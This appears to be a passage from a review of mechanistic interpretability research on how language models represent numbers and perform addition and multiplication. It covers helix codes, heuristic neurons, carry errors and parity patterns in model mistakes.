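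A mod-10 probe takes the embedding of one number as input, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the model can add. The readable code does seem to help a model learn addition. When Fu and colleagues then trained their models on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But the code isn't necessary, as they found when they trained other transformers only on addition, with every sum short enough to fit into one token. One of these networks eventually learned to add new pairs, although the probes stayed near chance for all of them.

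### A helix for each number

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, respectively. Each model has a vector for every token, which its layers update in turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vector at the first number, a, as a weighted combination of nine functions: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

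With a single period, these functions would trace a helix, a curve that goes round a circle while moving along a line. The line is needed to distinguish numbers such as 14 and 114, which have the same position on every circle because all four periods divide 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum such as a′+b, replaced the vector at a′ with the fitted helix vector for a different number a, and measured how much the logit of a+b rose. In the most responsive layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the model's actual vector for a, 6.83 with the circles without the line, and only 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of fitting nine functions doesn't explain the result.

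This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix, but it concerns only how the model represents one number. The helix worked almost as well for subtracting 23, achieving 7.05 of a possible 7.45, but less well for some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it achieved 5.16 of a possible 7.86, while the nine directions in which the vectors vary most achieved 6.65. These vectors therefore probably contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

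### From two helices to their sum

To see how GPT-J adds, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the last token, the equals sign, where the model produces the answer. They found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to this token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a+b, and later layers turn this helix into logits. In some layers, pasting in a fit to the vectors that used nine functions of a+b restored the right answer better than pasting in their projection onto the 27 directions in which they vary most.

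Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. A helix for a+b shows that the model represents the sum in the same kind of code as the inputs. It doesn't show how the model obtained the sum, because the Pizza procedure also ends with waves in a+b, and a lookup table could too. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know the exact mechanism. They suspect that the models multiply cosines and sines as in the formula for cos(a+b), but they couldn't isolate this step.

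They also replaced the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves, and the model kept about 75% of its original performance. But the fit for each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers and already includes waves in a+b, so it shows what the neurons respond to but not how earlier neurons produced those waves.

### Many narrow rules

Before the helix account, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In their view, each important neuron follows a narrow rule, or heuristic, and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

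The paper's running example is 226−68. One neuron in Llama-3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in this range. If a second neuron raised the logits of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both. A third neuron that raised the logits of numbers from 130 to 165 would single out 158. None of these neurons is precise enough to give the answer alone, but their effects on the logits add up.

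In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for the model to do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these neurons' activation for every pair of inputs and compared the plots with a list of rules. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the pairs that activated it most overlapped enough with the pairs the rule covers. By this test, 91% of the neurons followed a rule. The researchers chose the rules after looking at the plots, so the 91% partly reflects how well they described patterns they had already noticed.

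The researchers also tested the rules by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. Removing the neurons whose rules apply to a particular sum did much more damage than removing the same number of other neurons. These tests vary both inputs and show that the neurons matter for the sums on which they are active.

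The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail where too few rules applied, but the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The combined support for the correct answer was only slightly lower when the model failed.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the rules that neurons in three Llama-3 models follow when the same problem is written in symbols, in words and in computer code. It finds high agreement for every operation, though less for division. This supports the idea that the rules are a stable feature of these models.

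### Whether the two accounts conflict

For single neurons, the helix and the bag of heuristics conflict less than *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests. The paper treats the helix as an algorithm and the heuristics as pattern matching. But a neuron that is active when a+b ends in 4 follows a rule in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, and its activation is also a wave with period 10. Even a rule for a range of results can come from a wave with a long period, although a range that occurs only once, such as 150 to 180, also needs the linear part of the helix.

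A network whose neurons vote can still be using an algorithm. The neurons in He and colleagues' network for modular addition also vote, but their phases follow a common rule that makes the errors cancel.

The accounts differ on whether the neurons in a language model are coordinated in this way, because an algorithm made of waves needs such coordination and a bag of heuristics doesn't. Switching neurons off can't settle the question, because it shows that each group matters but not how the groups work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits can't settle it either, because they fitted each neuron separately. Settling it requires a study of how the outputs of several neurons add up.

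### August plus six

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the code for single inputs suggests a different operation from the one the model uses to combine them. Asked "What month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, computes 8+6=14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, with December next to January, which would suggest that it moves halfway round the circle (addition modulo 12). It uses the same method for weekdays and hours.

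The researchers first looked for where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. They trained a linear map to find a few directions that hold the month, and tested it with interchange interventions. For example, they pasted the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and checked whether the answer changed to December. At the last token, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the final answer began to work. Ordinary sums showed a similar change in the same layer, so the model combines the two inputs there.

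A probe found the month circle at the word "August" in every layer. But at the last token, it found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs.

Feucht and colleagues then pasted values from one task into another. "One month after February" and "seven months after August" both give March. If the model added on the month circle, it would have the same internal result for both. But when the researchers pasted these results into an ordinary sum, the model gave 3 for the first and 15 for the second.

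| Change inside the model | Predicted effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| paste the result of 6+8 into a question about months | answer February | about as reliable as the model's normal answers about months |
| paste the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum | answer 14 | over 60% success, counting 114 as correct, and never a month |
| do the same with questions about months that the model gets wrong | answer the correct sum | 63% success |
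| switch off 28 neurons in layer 18 | ordinary addition fails | accuracy falls from 95% to 24% |
| switch off all other neurons in layer 18 | ordinary addition survives | accuracy falls from 95% to 86% |

The swaps between tasks are especially strong evidence. A flexible map can make a swap succeed by doing the computation itself, but Feucht and colleagues trained a separate map for each task and did not train any of them to carry a sum from one task to another.

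The third row of the table also shows where some of the model's errors arise. For "twenty months after October", the model gives the wrong month, often because it computes 10+20=30 correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. The answer 114 in place of 14 fits the helix account, because the two numbers have the same position on every circle of the helix. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the pasted value doesn't specify the hundreds digit because the model never needs it for months.

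### Twenty-eight neurons

The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected them because their output weights point strongly in the directions that represent the sum. The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. For 8+6, the groups for periods 5 and 10 each only have to compute the position of 4, because 14 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or 10. For period 2, the remainder is 0.

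The neurons in this model can multiply, unlike the ReLU neurons in most of the small networks. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, applies a smooth relative of the ReLU to one of them, and multiplies the results. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mainly on the first quantity being added and one that depends mainly on the second. In one of these neurons, one factor is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Their product responds to pairs whose sum is one more than a multiple of 5.

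Each of the two factors depends on one input, and multiplying them produces the interaction. A single product of waves contains as much of a−b as of a+b, so the model still needs several neurons to get the sum. Feucht and colleagues drew each neuron's contribution as an arrow on the circle for its period. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows for each period add up to one that points to 22. Neurons that look like narrow rules individually therefore look like a computation with waves when their contributions are added. A bag of heuristics doesn't require this coordination. However, Feucht and colleagues don't derive it from the weights in general, whereas Yip and colleagues did so for a small transformer.

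The circle for period 100 could in principle distinguish all the sums, but neighbouring numbers lie so close together on it that a small error can confuse them. The model might use short periods because they reduce such errors. Switching off two neurons for period 2 made the model give more probability to answers next to the right one, which have the wrong parity.

The evidence that the circles alone carry the sum is weaker. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles in ordinary addition, then used the probes to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. This shifted the answers as predicted, but only when they made the circles ten times as large as in the model's normal activity. They take this as a sign that the circles may not fully control the later layers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study by a company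 involved in it, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason. Pasting doesn't have this weakness, because it inserts values the model itself produced, but the pasted directions may contain more than circles.

The study also does not explain the last step, reducing the sum modulo 12, and nobody knows how the model turns 14 into February. This step is difficult for the model. It answers 82% of the questions about months correctly when it has to add at most twelve months, and it makes most of its errors when the answer passes the end of the year.

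### Carries in long sums

These accounts of addition all concern numbers that fit into single tokens. For longer numbers, a model has to add column by column and carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the carry from the columns on the right before it has written them.

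Wen and colleagues propose that a language model estimates a "carry potential" for each digit of the answer. This is the sum of the column totals to the digit's right, with the nearest total divided by 10, the next by 100, and so on. In 123+392+136, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 14, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1+3+1+1 = 6. In the terms used for modular addition, the carry potential is additive, because every digit contributes to it separately, and the interaction between digits comes from rounding.

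If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors should occur mainly when the carry potential is close to a whole number, and the digit should be off by one. Wen and colleagues found this pattern. The vectors in the last layer also varied smoothly with the carry potential. The account of the noise is still partly an inference, because the researchers can't observe which carry the model used. They deduce it from the digit the model wrote, assuming that it added the column correctly.

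Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 made most of its errors where a column added up to 9 or 10, by carrying when it shouldn't or not carrying when it should. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made most of theirs by misaligning the two numbers and so adding the wrong digits together. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer groups digits in threes. A model can make this alignment mistake even when it represents every digit correctly, because the error is in which digits it combines.

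### Errors in multiplication

Long multiplication consists of many small products and sums, so noisy carries might explain its errors too. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this on 16,991 products, from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula of Wen and colleagues predicted the errors less accurately than a constant error rate would. The carry potential also varies much more in multiplication than in addition. It stays below 3 in sums of three numbers but reaches 17 in 99·99.

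When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the right parity (even or odd) in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% by chance.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

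The parity of the wrong tens digits is strong evidence against the explanation that these errors come from carrying incorrectly. A carry that is off by one changes the digit by one and therefore always changes its parity, so it can account for at most 7.3% of Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the tens digit. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one.

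Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more robustly than the exact digit, which fits the waves of period 2 that others have found. This is plausible, but a wave of period 2 in the whole product gives the parity of its last digit, not of its tens digit. The model would need a separate parity code for each digit, which is possible because Qwen models treat each digit as a token.

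The model would also have to combine the inputs quite well to get the parity of the tens digit right. The tens digit of a product depends on the carry from the last digits. This carry is 0 for 2·4=8 and 1 for 2·6=12, although 4 and 6 are both even, so knowing only whether each input digit is even or odd is not enough. Bolton and colleagues measured only the answers, so what happens inside the model is still unknown. They found no such effect in the Llama and Gemma models, whose accuracy may be too low for a pattern to show.

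Experiments with small transformers suggest that the hard part of multiplication is combining the right digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) finds that a transformer doesn't learn to connect distant digits under standard training, but does when it is trained to internalize intermediate steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) replies that the distance comes from how the problem is laid out, since each step of long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring digits and a carry.

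The way numbers are laid out can greatly affect a network's accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer got 89% of the products of four-digit numbers right with spaces between the digits, and 1% without them. The spaces contain no information about the digits, but they give the network extra positions at which to compute. Most of the remaining errors were off by one. The comparison used one model size and a single run without spaces.

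### Older models and short numbers

The evidence about single numbers covers far more models than the evidence about addition. Fu and colleagues found readable remainders in models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. The detailed accounts of addition come mainly from GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, all released between 2021 and 2024, though Nikankin and colleagues also tested a model with 70 billion weights. These accounts mainly cover numbers that fit into one token. The findings about the 28 neurons and the conversion from 14 to February come from Llama-3.1-8B alone.

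These mechanisms may not carry over to models that split numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B has a separate token for each digit and needs additional steps to combine them. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the importance of the carry makes it doubtful that models rely on the circuits found so far.

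The evidence on larger models is mostly records of right and wrong answers. Bie and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, using a prompt that told them not to write out any steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it then usually calculated the sum with a short program. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the program or copied the result incorrectly.
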